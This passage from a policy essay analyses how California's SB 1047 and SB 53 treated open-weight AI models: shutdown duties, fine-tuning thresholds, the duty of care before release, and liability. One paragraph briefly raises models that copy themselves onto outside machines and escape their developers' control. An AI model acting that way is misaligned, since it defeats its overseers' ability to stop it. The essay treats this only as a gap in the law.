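| A business customer's copy under a negotiated license | Unclear | Included on a cluster; otherwise depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

The full-shutdown clause would have been easiest to apply to hosted services. Many open-weight developers also run their models for paying users, and each would have needed a way to turn that service off. Shutting it down might achieve little, because other companies could keep serving the same model from their own copies.

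Machines that a developer rents are almost as clearly under its control as machines it owns. The early drafts expressly included any device "remotely provided by agreement". The final text dropped those words, but a developer can normally stop whatever it is running on rented machines, even though the cloud company owns the hardware.

Meta can terminate a user's Llama 3.1 license if the user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model. Meta therefore arguably controls the downloaded copy of every user who has broken the license if control means a legal right, but not if it means practical ability. The practical test fits the bill better, because the developer needed to be able to bring about a shutdown "promptly", and a right to sue a user it must first find does not provide that ability.

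Negotiated licenses are the hardest case. Suppose a bank runs a customized copy of a model on its own servers, under a contract with the developer. If the software needs a key that the developer renews every month, the developer can stop the copy by withholding the key, and probably controls it. If the contract only lets the developer cancel the license and demand that the bank delete the files, it is unclear whether the developer controls the copy. The developer could therefore have reduced the number of copies it had to be able to shut down by leaving the monthly key out of the contract.

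The same reasoning applies to copies that leave a developer's control without its consent. The shutdown duty would not have covered a stolen copy of a closed model, because the developer cannot shut that copy down. Nor would it have covered a model that had somehow copied itself onto outside machines. The committee described the duty as covering "rogue models" that developers "themselves control", which leaves out the most worrying kind, those that have escaped their developers' control. For theft and escape, the bill relied on security beforehand and incident reports afterward.

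### The cloud company's switch

SB 1047 placed a separate shutdown duty on operators of computing clusters. The February text required them to be able to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency", without defining an emergency or saying who would declare one. The June committee removed those words and applied the duty to the customer's machines. The Legislature's final text required operators to be able to shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control".

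The cluster operator's duty could affect users of open-weight models, although the developer's duty no longer did. A company that downloads a model and runs it on a rented cluster controls that copy, so the operator had to be able to switch off the machines running it. Once a customer was large enough, the clause applied to any model the customer ran, not only to covered models.

But the duty arose only when a customer used computing resources "sufficient to train a covered model", and few customers used that much. At the H100 speeds in the previous section's example, 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations, and 10,000 would need about 290 days. The bill did not specify a period for measuring this, so an operator might be unsure about a customer who rented 10,000 chips for a month, but not about a start-up serving a downloaded model from a few dozen.

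For most operators the switch would have been no burden, since cloud companies can already cut off customers who do not pay. The paperwork would have been more work. Operators would have had to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, ask whether they meant to train one, and keep records for seven years. Penalties would have been up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $10 million in total for related violations.

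The bill required only that cloud operators be able to shut customers down. It did not specify when they should do so, and after June it no longer mentioned emergencies. A customer worried about losing service would have had to rely on its contract with the operator for protection.

### Shutdown and deletion by court order

The February text also let a court order a full shutdown or "deletion of the covered model and the weights utilized in that model" if the Attorney General sued over a violation. The court could order deletion only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The June committee's version kept both remedies, though Wiener promised to rework enforcement with the Assembly Judiciary Committee.

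The final text dropped both express remedies and instead let the Attorney General seek an injunction, damages, and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". The change was smaller than it looks, because an injunction can require or forbid an action, so a judge could still have ordered a developer to close its hosted service or take the weights off its website. The requirement of harm or imminent threat now applied to the main civil penalties but not to injunctions. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz likewise understood the final bill to mean that a developer that failed to take reasonable care but caused no critical harm would face only injunctive relief.

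None of these orders would have retrieved published weights. The February text directed deletion orders at "the person responsible for a violation", and a developer under such an order could delete only its own files. Court orders were a real threat to a company that earned money hosting its open-weight model, but a much smaller one to people running their own copies.

### An exemption for the models that nobody can stop

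Mowshowitz had the opposite objection to the exemption. Commenting on the 5 June version, before the committee's rewrite, he agreed that it did not require open-weight developers to shut down other people's copies, and this bothered him. He argued that a shutdown capability is meant to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous, and that open-weight models "cannot comply with the actual safety need". Their developers had complained about a duty they could not meet, and the legislature had responded by making the exception "impossible to miss".

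He made the same point about incident reports, because a developer's duty to report also covered only the copies of its model that it controlled. If someone misused a downloaded copy, the developer might be the first to hear of it but have no clear duty to tell the state.

This description of the shutdown clause is accurate. The clause required a working off switch for a model served only from its developer's machines, but for an equally dangerous published model it required only that the developer be able to stop its own copies. Developers therefore had a lighter duty for the model that was harder to stop. A company choosing between the two kinds of release would have had a small incentive to publish, though hardly a decisive one, since a switch for one's own servers costs little.

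It is harder to say what the legislature should have done instead. A duty to stop other people's copies would have effectively banned publishing covered models, and the bill's drafters denied that they wanted a ban. The bill instead required developers to assess a model before publishing it and forbade release if an unreasonable risk remained. For an open-weight model, safety under the bill depended entirely on that assessment, because nobody could correct a mistake by switching the model off. Mowshowitz's argument is therefore a better case for stricter testing before publication than against the exemption.

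### The disclosure that SB 53 dropped

California returned to the subject in July 2025 with a much weaker proposal. The Assembly privacy committee's amendments to SB 53 would have required large developers to state in their published safety protocols whether they could promptly shut down copies of their models. The committee stressed that this was only a disclosure requirement, so a developer without a shutdown capability could comply by saying so.

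The committee excluded open-weight models even from this provision because, according to its analysis, their developers do not control them and so cannot fully shut them down "under any circumstance". The proposed wording was a little less absolute. It referred to copies "owned and controlled by the large developer", which would seem to include the hosted service of a company that had also published its model's weights.

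This accommodation made less sense than the one in SB 1047. A developer cannot shut down other people's copies of its model, but it can easily disclose this. That disclosure would have given the public useful information about a frontier model.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not require developers to disclose anything about shutdown. The proposal to require this was gone by the version of 5 September 2025. The committee's analysis of that version lists simpler disclosure requirements among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns, but does not mention this change specifically. The law does require a large frontier developer to describe how it approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", and the developer may include any off switch it has in that description.

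SB 53 uses the word "control" in a different sense, listing "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" as a critical safety incident. The law does not specify whose control it means. The phrase fits a model that escapes the control of the people running it, but it is unclear whether a developer that published its model's weights could lose control it never had over other people's copies.

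## Responsibility for fine-tuned and modified copies

In its final form, SB 1047's shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, but several of the bill's other duties also covered copies that other people had downloaded and modified. The definition of "developer" determined who had duties under the bill, and the definition of "covered model derivative" determined which copies those duties covered.

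In the California Legislature's final text, a developer is a person who performs the initial training of a covered model. A person can do this by training a new model above the thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, or by fine-tuning an existing covered model, or a derivative of one, with at least 3×10^25 FLOP of additional compute costing more than $10 million. Anyone who passes this fine-tuning threshold has made a new covered model and has the same duties for it as the original developer had for the first one.

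A covered model derivative is a copy that has not changed enough to count as a new covered model. The definition lists four kinds:

- an unmodified copy;
- a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, such as access to a search engine;
- a copy that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 FLOP, subject to a badly worded cost condition;
- a copy combined with other software.

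Making a derivative did not turn anyone into a developer. The original developer remained the only person with duties concerning that copy.

### How the threshold changed

Until June 2024 the bill had no fine-tuning threshold. It defined a "derivative model" as any modified or unmodified copy and excluded only "an entirely independently trained" model. If a company published a covered model and a rival trained it further with ten times the original compute, the result was still a derivative, so the first company could be responsible for a system that was mostly the rival's work. Mowshowitz considered this the biggest problem with the early drafts.

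The California Legislature's 5 June version of the bill stopped treating a model as a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the original training compute. Mowshowitz had suggested a similar change, arguing that below that level the original developer had done most of the work and should bear the consequences. His argument would also support a higher threshold, since at 25 percent the original developer has still done four-fifths of the total training.

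Fine-tuners could calculate a percentage-based threshold only if they knew how much compute the original training had used. The 5 June version therefore required developers who made fine-tuning possible to give others enough information to work out the threshold.

The 25 percent rule also left a gap, because it determined when a model stopped being a derivative but not whether the result was a covered model. If the 10^26 test counted only the new training, someone who added 26 percent more compute to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have produced a model that was neither a derivative nor covered, and nobody would have been responsible for it.

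Later that month the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the percentage with a fixed 3×10^25 FLOP. It put the same figure into the definition of a covered model, which closed the gap.

| Original training compute | Threshold under the 25 percent rule | Fixed threshold | Fixed threshold as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.5×10^25 | 3×10^25 | 30% |
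| 5×10^26 FLOP | 1.25×10^26 | 3×10^25 | 6% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2.5×10^26 | 3×10^25 | 3% |

The fixed figure made the original developer responsible for slightly more fine-tuning than before if its model was just large enough to be covered, and for less if the model was trained with more than 1.2×10^26 FLOP. Companies that published the largest models therefore gained the most. Fine-tuners no longer needed to know how much compute the original model had used, and the committee dropped the duty to tell them. They still needed to know whether the model was covered, but under the final bill they could have checked whether its developer had published a safety protocol for it.

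The committee closed two loopholes in the same rewrite. Developers could no longer copy a model onto other machines and claim the copy was exempt, because their duties now covered derivatives as well as the original.

The other loophole was in the old definition of "developer", which covered anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model but excluded computing clusters, application developers using other people's models, and end users, among others. The committee asked whether OpenAI would stop being a developer if it bought a cluster and used it only to train its next model. The new definition had no exclusions and depended only on who had trained the model. People who built products on downloaded models lost an express exemption, but they no longer needed one unless they did a very large amount of fine-tuning.

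In August, Wiener added the $10 million floor. Writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, Nathan Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less than $10 million on compute for fine-tuning would not be a developer and "thus has no obligations". The state agency could not have changed this figure or the $100 million one by regulation.

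The August amendments also required a single person to reach the whole threshold. As Calvin noted, an open-weight model may already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release. If earlier fine-tuning had counted, someone who added a little more could have unknowingly become a developer. Calvin expected the common law to stop people from splitting a large run among themselves to stay under the threshold. The bill's definition of "person" probably already prevented this, because it included a "group of persons acting in concert".

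This rule did not settle who was responsible when unconnected people fine-tuned a model in turn. Suppose one company fine-tunes a model with 2×10^25 FLOP and publishes the result, and another company later fine-tunes that copy with the same amount. Neither company is a developer, but the final copy has had 4×10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning in total, more than the definition of a derivative allows. A court could have counted each round separately and left the original developer responsible, or added the rounds together and found a covered model with no developer.

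### Three fine-tuners and one model

Suppose a developer publishes a covered model that uses 400 billion parameters for each token. Three parties download the model and fine-tune it on the chips from the earlier cost example, which perform 4×10^14 useful operations per second and rent for $2 an hour.

If a hobbyist fine-tunes a 400-billion-parameter model on 200,000 tokens, the training takes 4.8×10^17 FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. That is 20 minutes of one chip's time and costs 67 cents. A real run would cost more, because a model this large has to be spread over many chips and the hobbyist would probably go through the data several times. But even a thousand times as much computing would cost only $670.

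A start-up spends $10 million. That buys 5 million chip-hours, or 7.2×10^24 FLOP, which is 24 percent of the compute threshold.

A large firm uses just over 3×10^25 FLOP. It needs about 21 million chip-hours and spends about $42 million.

| Fine-tuner | Added compute | Cost | Is the fine-tuner a developer? | Who answers for the new copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 4.8×10^17 FLOP | Under $1 | No | Original developer |
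| Start-up | 7.2×10^24 FLOP | $10 million | No | Original developer |
| Large firm | Just over 3×10^25 FLOP | $42 million | Yes | The firm |

The last column follows the sponsors' understanding of the bill, which the final wording does not fully support.

At these prices the $10 million floor exempts nobody, because anyone who reaches the compute threshold has already spent four times that much. The floor can exempt a developer only if 3×10^25 FLOP costs less than $10 million. On the chip in the example, that requires a price below 48 cents an hour. On Nvidia's newer B200, at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, it requires a price below $1.08 an hour with 16-bit numbers, and the cutoff could be as high as $2.16 with 8-bit numbers. Mowshowitz presumed in August 2024 that the cost would fall below $10 million by January 2027. That would have required a drop of more than three-quarters from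 the price in the example, which is more plausible with newer chips and 8-bit training than with H100s.

The cost floor would have mattered sooner if the state had lowered the compute threshold for fine-tuning. A regulation could have cut that threshold to 10^24 FLOP, an amount of compute that costs about $1.4 million in the example. With the floor, a start-up would still have had no duties unless it used more than 7.2×10^24 FLOP.

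The original developer still had some responsibility related to the large firm's model. The developer's safety protocol had to describe how its tests addressed the possibility that someone could use the original model to "create another covered model" in a way that might cause critical harm.

### The committee's doubt about its own threshold

The committee doubted that developers could do what the fixed threshold required. It wrote that the original developer was responsible for "guaranteeing the safety" of a model through fine-tuning worth nearly a third of its original compute, and that "it is not clear that this is possible". It cited GPT-4's reported 13 trillion training tokens and OpenAI's figure of roughly 200,000 tokens for fine-tuning that changes a model's behavior. Thirty percent of 13 trillion is 3.9 trillion, so the original developer would have been responsible for fine-tuning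 on up to about 20 million times as many tokens as OpenAI's figure.

The committee kept the figure anyway but let a state body revise it from 2027. It hoped that by then there would be better evidence of how much fine-tuning it takes to make a safe model unsafe.

The comparison overstates the problem in one respect. OpenAI's figure was for any noticeable change in behavior, and most changes are harmless. Teaching a model a dangerous skill it lacks may take far more data than changing its tone. But if a model already has the dangerous knowledge and has merely been trained not to share it, a small amount of fine-tuning might remove the refusals, so the committee's worry was justified for such models.

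The committee's own draft required "reasonable assurance" of safety and stated that this did not mean full certainty, so "guaranteeing" was also too strong a word. The August amendments replaced that standard with reasonable care.

If a much lower threshold, such as 200,000 tokens, had shifted responsibility to the fine-tuner, the hobbyist would have needed a safety protocol and an annual audit, and the original developer would have had little reason to care whether its safeguards survived a 67-cent fine-tuning run. Mowshowitz objected to ending the developer's responsibility at the first fine-tuning because developers could add precautions that were trivial to undo. He argued that such a rule would be close to having no rules for open models.

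The California Chamber of Commerce argued instead, in the letter quoted by the committee, that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, because the developer could not foresee or block every use. SB 1047 did not stop anyone from suing or prosecuting that user. But its duties and penalties did not apply to a malicious fine-tuner below the threshold, so only the original developer had obligations under the bill.

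### Duties for copies outside the developer's control

The final text applied some duties to every derivative and others only to derivatives "controlled by the developer".

| Every derivative | Only derivatives the developer controlled |
|---|---|
| Test whether derivatives pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Protect them against theft, misuse and unsafe modification |
| Take reasonable care to add safeguards before release | Be able to shut them down |
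| Withhold the model if a derivative poses an unreasonable risk | Make sure staff working on them follow the safety protocol |
| Take reasonable care to make harm traceable to the derivative that caused it | Report safety incidents within 72 hours |

A developer could do most of the work in the left column before publishing the weights. The duties in the right column require continuing access to the copy, which an open-weight developer gives up. The division is therefore fairly sensible, although it made a lot depend on the decision to publish.

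The annual statement of compliance fell between the two. In it, the developer had to assess the harm that derivatives might cause, including derivatives it did not control. But the developer had to file the statement only while the covered model, or a derivative it controlled, remained in use or available. A company that closed its hosted service and took the weights off its website could have argued that it no longer had to file, even if thousands of people still ran their own copies.

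The California Legislature's 5 June version had a stricter traceability duty, which required developers to make harm traceable to the model "and any user responsible". Developers of open-weight models often don't know who their users are. The committee removed the reference to users, and the remaining duty applied only "to the extent reasonably possible". To meet this duty, a developer might have tried to train a recognizable pattern into the model's output, though someone who fine-tuned the model could perhaps have removed it.

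Developers could not use a license to pass their liability to people who modified their models. The California Legislature's final text voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. A license could still forbid dangerous uses, and the developer could still sue a user who broke it.

The August amendments limited which harms counted. Calvin gave the example of a bad actor who makes a safe model highly dangerous by modifying it, but who could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily. In that case, the original developer would not have "caused" or "materially enabled" the harm. This limit would have protected few developers of covered models, because hardly anyone can build a model of that size from scratch. It would have protected them more where a much smaller model would have served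 the bad actor equally well.

### Did modifying a model bring a user under the bill?

Andreessen Horowitz argued in its August 2024 letter that the bill set no minimum size or cost for derivatives. The firm quoted the part of the definition about modifications unrelated to fine-tuning and concluded that the bill would apply to anyone who changed a covered model, however slightly. It added that this would include start-ups, particularly those relying on open-weight models.

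A start-up that connected a covered model to its customer database would have made a derivative, however little it spent. This would not have made the start-up a developer, so it would not have taken on the duties the bill gave to developers. The definition of a derivative instead extended the original developer's duties to more copies.

The version of the bill that the letter criticized does not support the claim either. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) summarized the 3 July text and listed duties for developers of covered models and operators of computing clusters, but none for people who merely modified a model. Under the committee's June definition, a fine-tuner already had to use at least 3×10^25 FLOP to count as a developer. The definition did not yet include a minimum cost, but that much compute cost $42 million in the example.

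The letter would have been right to warn of indirect effects. Foley & Lardner advised that developers who licensed their models to others would need to make sure nobody could retrain the models to have hazardous capabilities. A company worried about this might restrict fine-tuning or withhold its weights. Start-ups would then have had fewer models to build on, even though the bill imposed no direct requirements on them.

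### The cost condition in the final text

The final definition of a derivative appears to contain a drafting mistake. It includes a copy fine-tuned with compute "not exceeding" 3×10^25 FLOP, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, a fine-tuned copy counts as a derivative under this clause only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A hobbyist's copy would not qualify, and neither would a start-up's copy if the fine-tuning cost exactly $10 million.

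The table compares the literal wording with Mowshowitz's summary, in which the original developer remained responsible unless the fine-tuner passed both thresholds.

| Added compute | Cost | Literal reading of the fine-tuning clauses | Mowshowitz's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3×10^25 FLOP | Up to $10 million | Neither a derivative nor a new covered model | Derivative |
| Up to 3×10^25 FLOP | Over $10 million | Derivative | Derivative |
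| Over 3×10^25 FLOP | Up to $10 million | Neither a derivative nor a new covered model | Derivative |
| Over 3×10^25 FLOP | Over $10 million | New covered model | New covered model |

The sponsors evidently understood the bill as Mowshowitz did. Calvin described the $10 million floor as protection for people who fine-tune, and in his example of the bad actor he assumed that the original developer might be liable for a modified copy. Nothing in his overview suggests that cheap fine-tuning would release the original developer from liability.

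The drafters most likely added the cost condition to the definition of a covered model, where it makes sense, and then copied it into the definition of a derivative, where it should have been reversed. The 3 July version had no cost condition in either place. The California Legislature's comparison of the last two versions shows the same faulty wording in both the 22 August text and the final one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) repeated the condition without comment. The two $10 million figures would also have diverged over time, because the bill adjusted only the one in the definition of a covered model for inflation.

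Other clauses might have covered cheaply fine-tuned copies anyway. A copy "combined with other software" is a derivative regardless of cost, and people nearly always run a model as part of a larger program. But if that clause included every fine-tuned copy in an application, the separate clause on fine-tuning would have almost no purpose, and courts usually avoid such readings. One could also argue that a lightly fine-tuned copy is itself a covered model, since its weights result from more than 10^26 FLOP of training.

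The testing duties support the sponsors' reading more strongly. A developer's protocol had to describe how its tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning of any size. The developer also had to assess whether the covered model itself could "materially enable" a critical harm. Publishing a model that anyone could make dangerous for a few dollars might well materially enable such a harm, whether or not the altered copy counted as a derivative.

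A court would probably have adopted the sponsors' reading. The bill required courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, and the literal reading would have made the original developer responsible for expensive fine-tuning but not for the cheap kind that had worried the committee most. A developer facing a large penalty could still have made a respectable argument for the literal reading, because courts are often reluctant to correct a statute's wording in order to punish someone.

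## The duty of care before weights are published

A developer can do little about its weights once it has published them, so an open-weight developer had to meet most of SB 1047's safety duties before release. The bill at first let developers avoid most of its requirements by ruling out dangerous abilities. Legislators changed the standard twice in 2024, first to require "reasonable assurance" of safety from every developer, and then to require "reasonable care".

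### From an exemption to reasonable care

The earliest standard, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis, required developers to decide before training a model whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. A hazardous capability was the ability to help cause one of the bill's listed mass harms in a way that would be significantly harder without such a model. Abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model counted too, and developers had to leave a margin for safety. Legislators first called a favorable finding a "positive safety determination" and later a "limited duty exemption".

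The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", arguing that a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet and could not train it without first making the determination. The timing was odd, but the Chamber was wrong that training had to wait for the determination. Under the 5 June version of the California bill, a developer without an exemption could still train its model if it adopted the bill's safeguards and no unreasonable risk remained. It could then test the finished model and claim the exemption.

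The same version excused a developer's honest mistake about the exemption if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until the developer complied. This would have been little help to an open-weight developer, because people might discover a dangerous ability long after those 30 days. The developer also had to take account of risks that any maker of a comparable model had identified by the time of release, and not knowing about those findings was no excuse.

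The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption later in June. It saw little sense in exempting some models from a bill that treated all models above a certain size as risky. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on LessWrong, objected that the change made the bill more costly without improving safety. The objection is fair for models that testing shows to be harmless. Open-weight developers lost less than others because few of them could have qualified for the exemption.

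"Reasonable assurance" then became the standard for every covered model. The developer's protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that neither the model nor its derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its tests had to be sufficient to support that conclusion. Opponents said that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" safety, and a group of Caltech researchers called the task virtually impossible. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) pointed out that the bill's text at the time expressly did not require full or practical certainty.

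In August, Wiener replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Calvin explained that models can behave in unexpected ways and that nobody can foresee every harm. Suppose a developer runs every known test, finds nothing and publishes the weights, and six months later someone discovers how to bring out a dangerous ability. The developer has a good defense under reasonable care, but under reasonable assurance the Attorney General could have argued that the tests were never sufficient. Brookings judged that the change probably meant less rigor in safety but more legal certainty, because courts have centuries of experience with reasonable care.

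The California Legislature's final text listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it followed the protocol;
- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously it investigated, documented and managed the risks of critical harm.

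These factors were "relevant but not conclusive". Most came from the 5 June version, which listed similar factors for model jury instructions that California's courts could choose to adopt.

The first developer to publish an open-weight covered model would have been compared with companies that served their models from their own computers and could monitor users, block requests and close accounts. A jury might have found the open-weight developer's protocol inferior because it lacked these measures. The developer could have answered that it had compensated with stricter testing before release, and the fourth consideration would have supported that answer.

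### The rule against release

The final bill prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The 5 June version had required developers to "refrain" from such a release. After checking the dictionary definition of "refrain", the Assembly committee worried that developers would only have to try their best not to release the model, so it replaced the word with an explicit prohibition.

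The final text changed the committee's wording from an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause or enable critical harm to one that it "will". This favored open-weight developers because almost any capable model can contribute to a disaster under some conditions, and the final wording shifted the focus to how likely that was.

The prohibition itself did not mention reasonable care. Under a strict reading, a developer that tested carefully but missed an unreasonable risk would still have violated it. But courts usually judge a risk by what the person knew or should have known at the time, and they would probably have done the same here.

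The bill did not define "unreasonable" either. American courts often think about the question with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A person is negligent for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. One available precaution for an open-weight developer is to keep the weights private and serve the model itself. The burden then includes the research, competition and cheap access that the public loses.

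Suppose that publishing a model, instead of serving it, adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $500 million disaster. The expected harm is $500,000, and the benefits of publishing a leading model could easily exceed that. If the disaster would cost $50 billion, the expected harm is $50 million and the decision is much closer. But nobody has a reliable figure for the probability.

### Critical harm and causation

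The final definition of critical harm was narrower than catastrophe in general. A cyberattack counted only if it hit critical infrastructure and the model carried it out or gave "precise instructions" for it. Harm from a model acting with limited human oversight counted only if the same conduct by a human would have been a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Both categories also required mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

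The covered model or a derivative had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. The June committee text had only "enabled", which might have included trivial help, such as correcting the grammar in an attacker's notes. The final bill did not define "materially". Calvin took it to follow ordinary tort law, under which a developer would not be responsible if its model had not helped the attacker. The bill left the courts to decide harder cases, in which a model makes an attack faster or cheaper but not newly possible.

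The bill also excluded harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere. Early drafts had covered only harm that would have been significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The Assembly committee thought this test excluded too much. A robot on a stabbing spree, it said, might fall outside the bill because its creator could just as easily have picked up a knife. The committee therefore limited the exclusion to harm from publicly accessible information, although it admitted that this solution was imperfect.

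In August, Wiener narrowed the exclusion again, so that it applied only if an "ordinary person" could reasonably have found the information in public without help from a covered model or a derivative. Calvin gave the example of a weapon made by combining obscure virology papers, which would still count as a critical harm even though the papers were public. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My takes on SB 1047* objected that the meaning was unclear, because the "ordinary person" of tort law seems to know very little, especially about computers. The exclusion depended on what such a person could reasonably access, not what they already knew, so it was wider than this suggests. But it was unclear whether a technical paper was accessible to someone who could download it but not understand it.

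The limit on sources mattered especially for open-weight models. A developer could not have excused its release by showing that another covered model gave the same answers, but it could have pointed to a smaller open-weight model outside the bill if an ordinary person could reasonably get the information there. As uncovered open models improved, the exclusion would have applied to more of the information covered models could output. The exclusion would not have protected a developer whose model carried out an attack itself, because that harm comes from the model's actions.

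To hold anyone responsible, investigators would also have needed to know which model was involved. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a company serving a model can log its use, but victims of a cyberattack carried out with a downloaded model will often struggle to show which model the attacker used. This gives developers a perverse incentive to publish weights, the riskier kind of release. SB 1047's traceability duty would have weakened this incentive, though perhaps only slightly for a copy running on a stranger's computer.

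### Penalties and damages

The main civil penalty applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Its maximum was 10 percent of the market cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP at the earlier example's price of $2 per chip-hour, those maximums would have been about $14 million and $42 million.

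Under the final text, the Attorney General could seek an injunction without any harm having occurred, and the harm that triggered a penalty did not have to be a critical harm. A developer that skipped its tests and published the weights might therefore have faced a court order before anyone was hurt. The Attorney General could also have argued that publishing a dangerous model was an imminent threat in itself, because nobody could recall it. Brookings described the Attorney General's power more narrowly, writing that the office could sue only when a critical harm had occurred or was imminent.

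The $14 million penalty was less than 3 percent of the $500 million threshold for some critical harms. Damages were the greater financial risk. The Attorney General could seek both ordinary damages and punitive damages, which California courts award for especially bad conduct. If a company had unreasonably structured itself to avoid liability, the court could make its affiliates pay too, so releasing weights through a subsidiary with no assets would not reliably have avoided liability.

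### What negligence law already required

California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that this general duty protects everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk, including people who have no contract with the company. In one of its hypothetical cases, which closely resembles a careless open-weight release, a company releases a powerful model without properly checking how people might misuse it or adding reasonably effective safeguards. Someone then uses the model to write a computer worm that they could not otherwise have made. According to the paper, the company would plausibly be liable under existing law.

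An open license does not remove the duty of care, because giving something away for the public good does not excuse failing to take it. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, traces the idea of an exception for open source back to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits.

But the outcome of such a case is hard to predict. Courts often excuse a defendant when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable, but developers have weakened that defense by warning publicly about misuse. Courts in different states have disagreed about whether gun manufacturers are liable for shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states could differ over AI in the same way.

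Victims would also need to prove causation, although courts sometimes relax this requirement. Ramakrishnan cites Judge Guido Calabresi's federal appeals ruling in *Zuchowicz v. United States*, under which a jury may infer that negligence caused an accident if the act was negligent because it increased the chance of that kind of accident. An open-weight developer that had skipped obvious tests therefore could not rely on a lack of usage records to avoid liability.

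| Question | Ordinary negligence law | Final SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sues? | Injured people | The Attorney General |
| When? | Usually after harm | Before harm for an injunction; after harm or an imminent threat for the main penalties |
| What must the developer do before release? | Take reasonable care, with no fixed list of steps | Take reasonable care, test, record the results and follow a written protocol |
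| What could it have to pay? | Damages, sometimes punitive | Damages, sometimes punitive, plus civil penalties |

The bill thus added more to developers' procedures than to their underlying duty. It would also have strengthened lawsuits by victims, although they could not have sued under the bill itself. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. A victim could have cited a developer's violation of SB 1047 as evidence in an ordinary lawsuit, which the bill expressly left available.

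In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, the AI critic Gary Marcus reports that Ramakrishnan told him SB 1047 mostly clarified liability that probably existed already but was not widely known. This is persuasive as a description of damages, but it leaves out the effect of requiring companies to look for risks. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason not to investigate, because plaintiffs can use what it finds. Ramakrishnan makes this point in the 2026 article and concludes that liability needs to be combined with regulation before release. SB 1047 would have required companies to test and made it harder for them to stay silent.

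In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) wanted developers to be strictly liable, paying for harm even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan's article gives a good reason to prefer negligence for open-weight releases. Under either rule, a developer might publish a model partly because victims would struggle to trace the harm. Under negligence, choosing the riskier kind of release without an adequate reason can count against the developer, whereas under strict liability the developer's reasons don't affect whether it is liable.

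Some states might also apply product liability law, parts of which are stricter than negligence. A federal trial court in Florida has held that a chatbot is a product, but whether AI models in general are products remains unsettled. Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the situations that may fall outside product liability even if they are.

### The disclaimers in open licenses

Most open licenses provide software "as is" and disclaim liability for damage. The MIT and Apache licenses, which many open-weight developers use, both do this. SB 1047 would have voided any contract term waiving or limiting liability for a violation of the bill.

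This was less of a change than it might seem, because a disclaimer binds, at most, the people who accept the license. If someone used a downloaded model to attack a power grid, the disclaimer would have offered no protection anyway against claims by the grid's owners, its customers or the Attorney General, since none of them agreed to the license.

The clause mattered more for claims by users and for promises to reimburse the developer. Meta's Llama 3.1 license requires users to cover Meta's costs if a third party sues over their use of the model. If Meta had published a covered model on those terms and violated SB 1047, it could not have used the license to pass the resulting liability to a start-up that had downloaded the model.

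The rest of the license would have stayed in force, and the disclaimer would still have applied to an ordinary bug that crashed a user's server. The clause did not affect licenses for models outside the bill, so developers of small open-weight models had no reason to change their licenses because of SB 1047.

### Regulating release or deployment

Jeremy Howard opposed attaching these duties to release at all. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), he distinguished releasing a model, which means giving others its weights and code, from deploying it, or running it as part of a working system. He argued that weights are a list of numbers that do nothing until someone connects them to inputs and outputs, so harm can occur only after deployment. He also compared a general-purpose model to a pen or a computer, because nobody can guarantee that it will never be put to bad use. Howard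 concluded that requiring developers to show that a model is safe before release would prevent them from releasing it.

Howard proposed regulating "covered systems", counting the compute of all the models inside them. Whoever ran a system could test how it behaved in practice, monitor its inputs and outputs, and have people check its decisions. He thought this would achieve Wiener's aims without hurting open source, because a developer can install safeguards in a system but not in a model.

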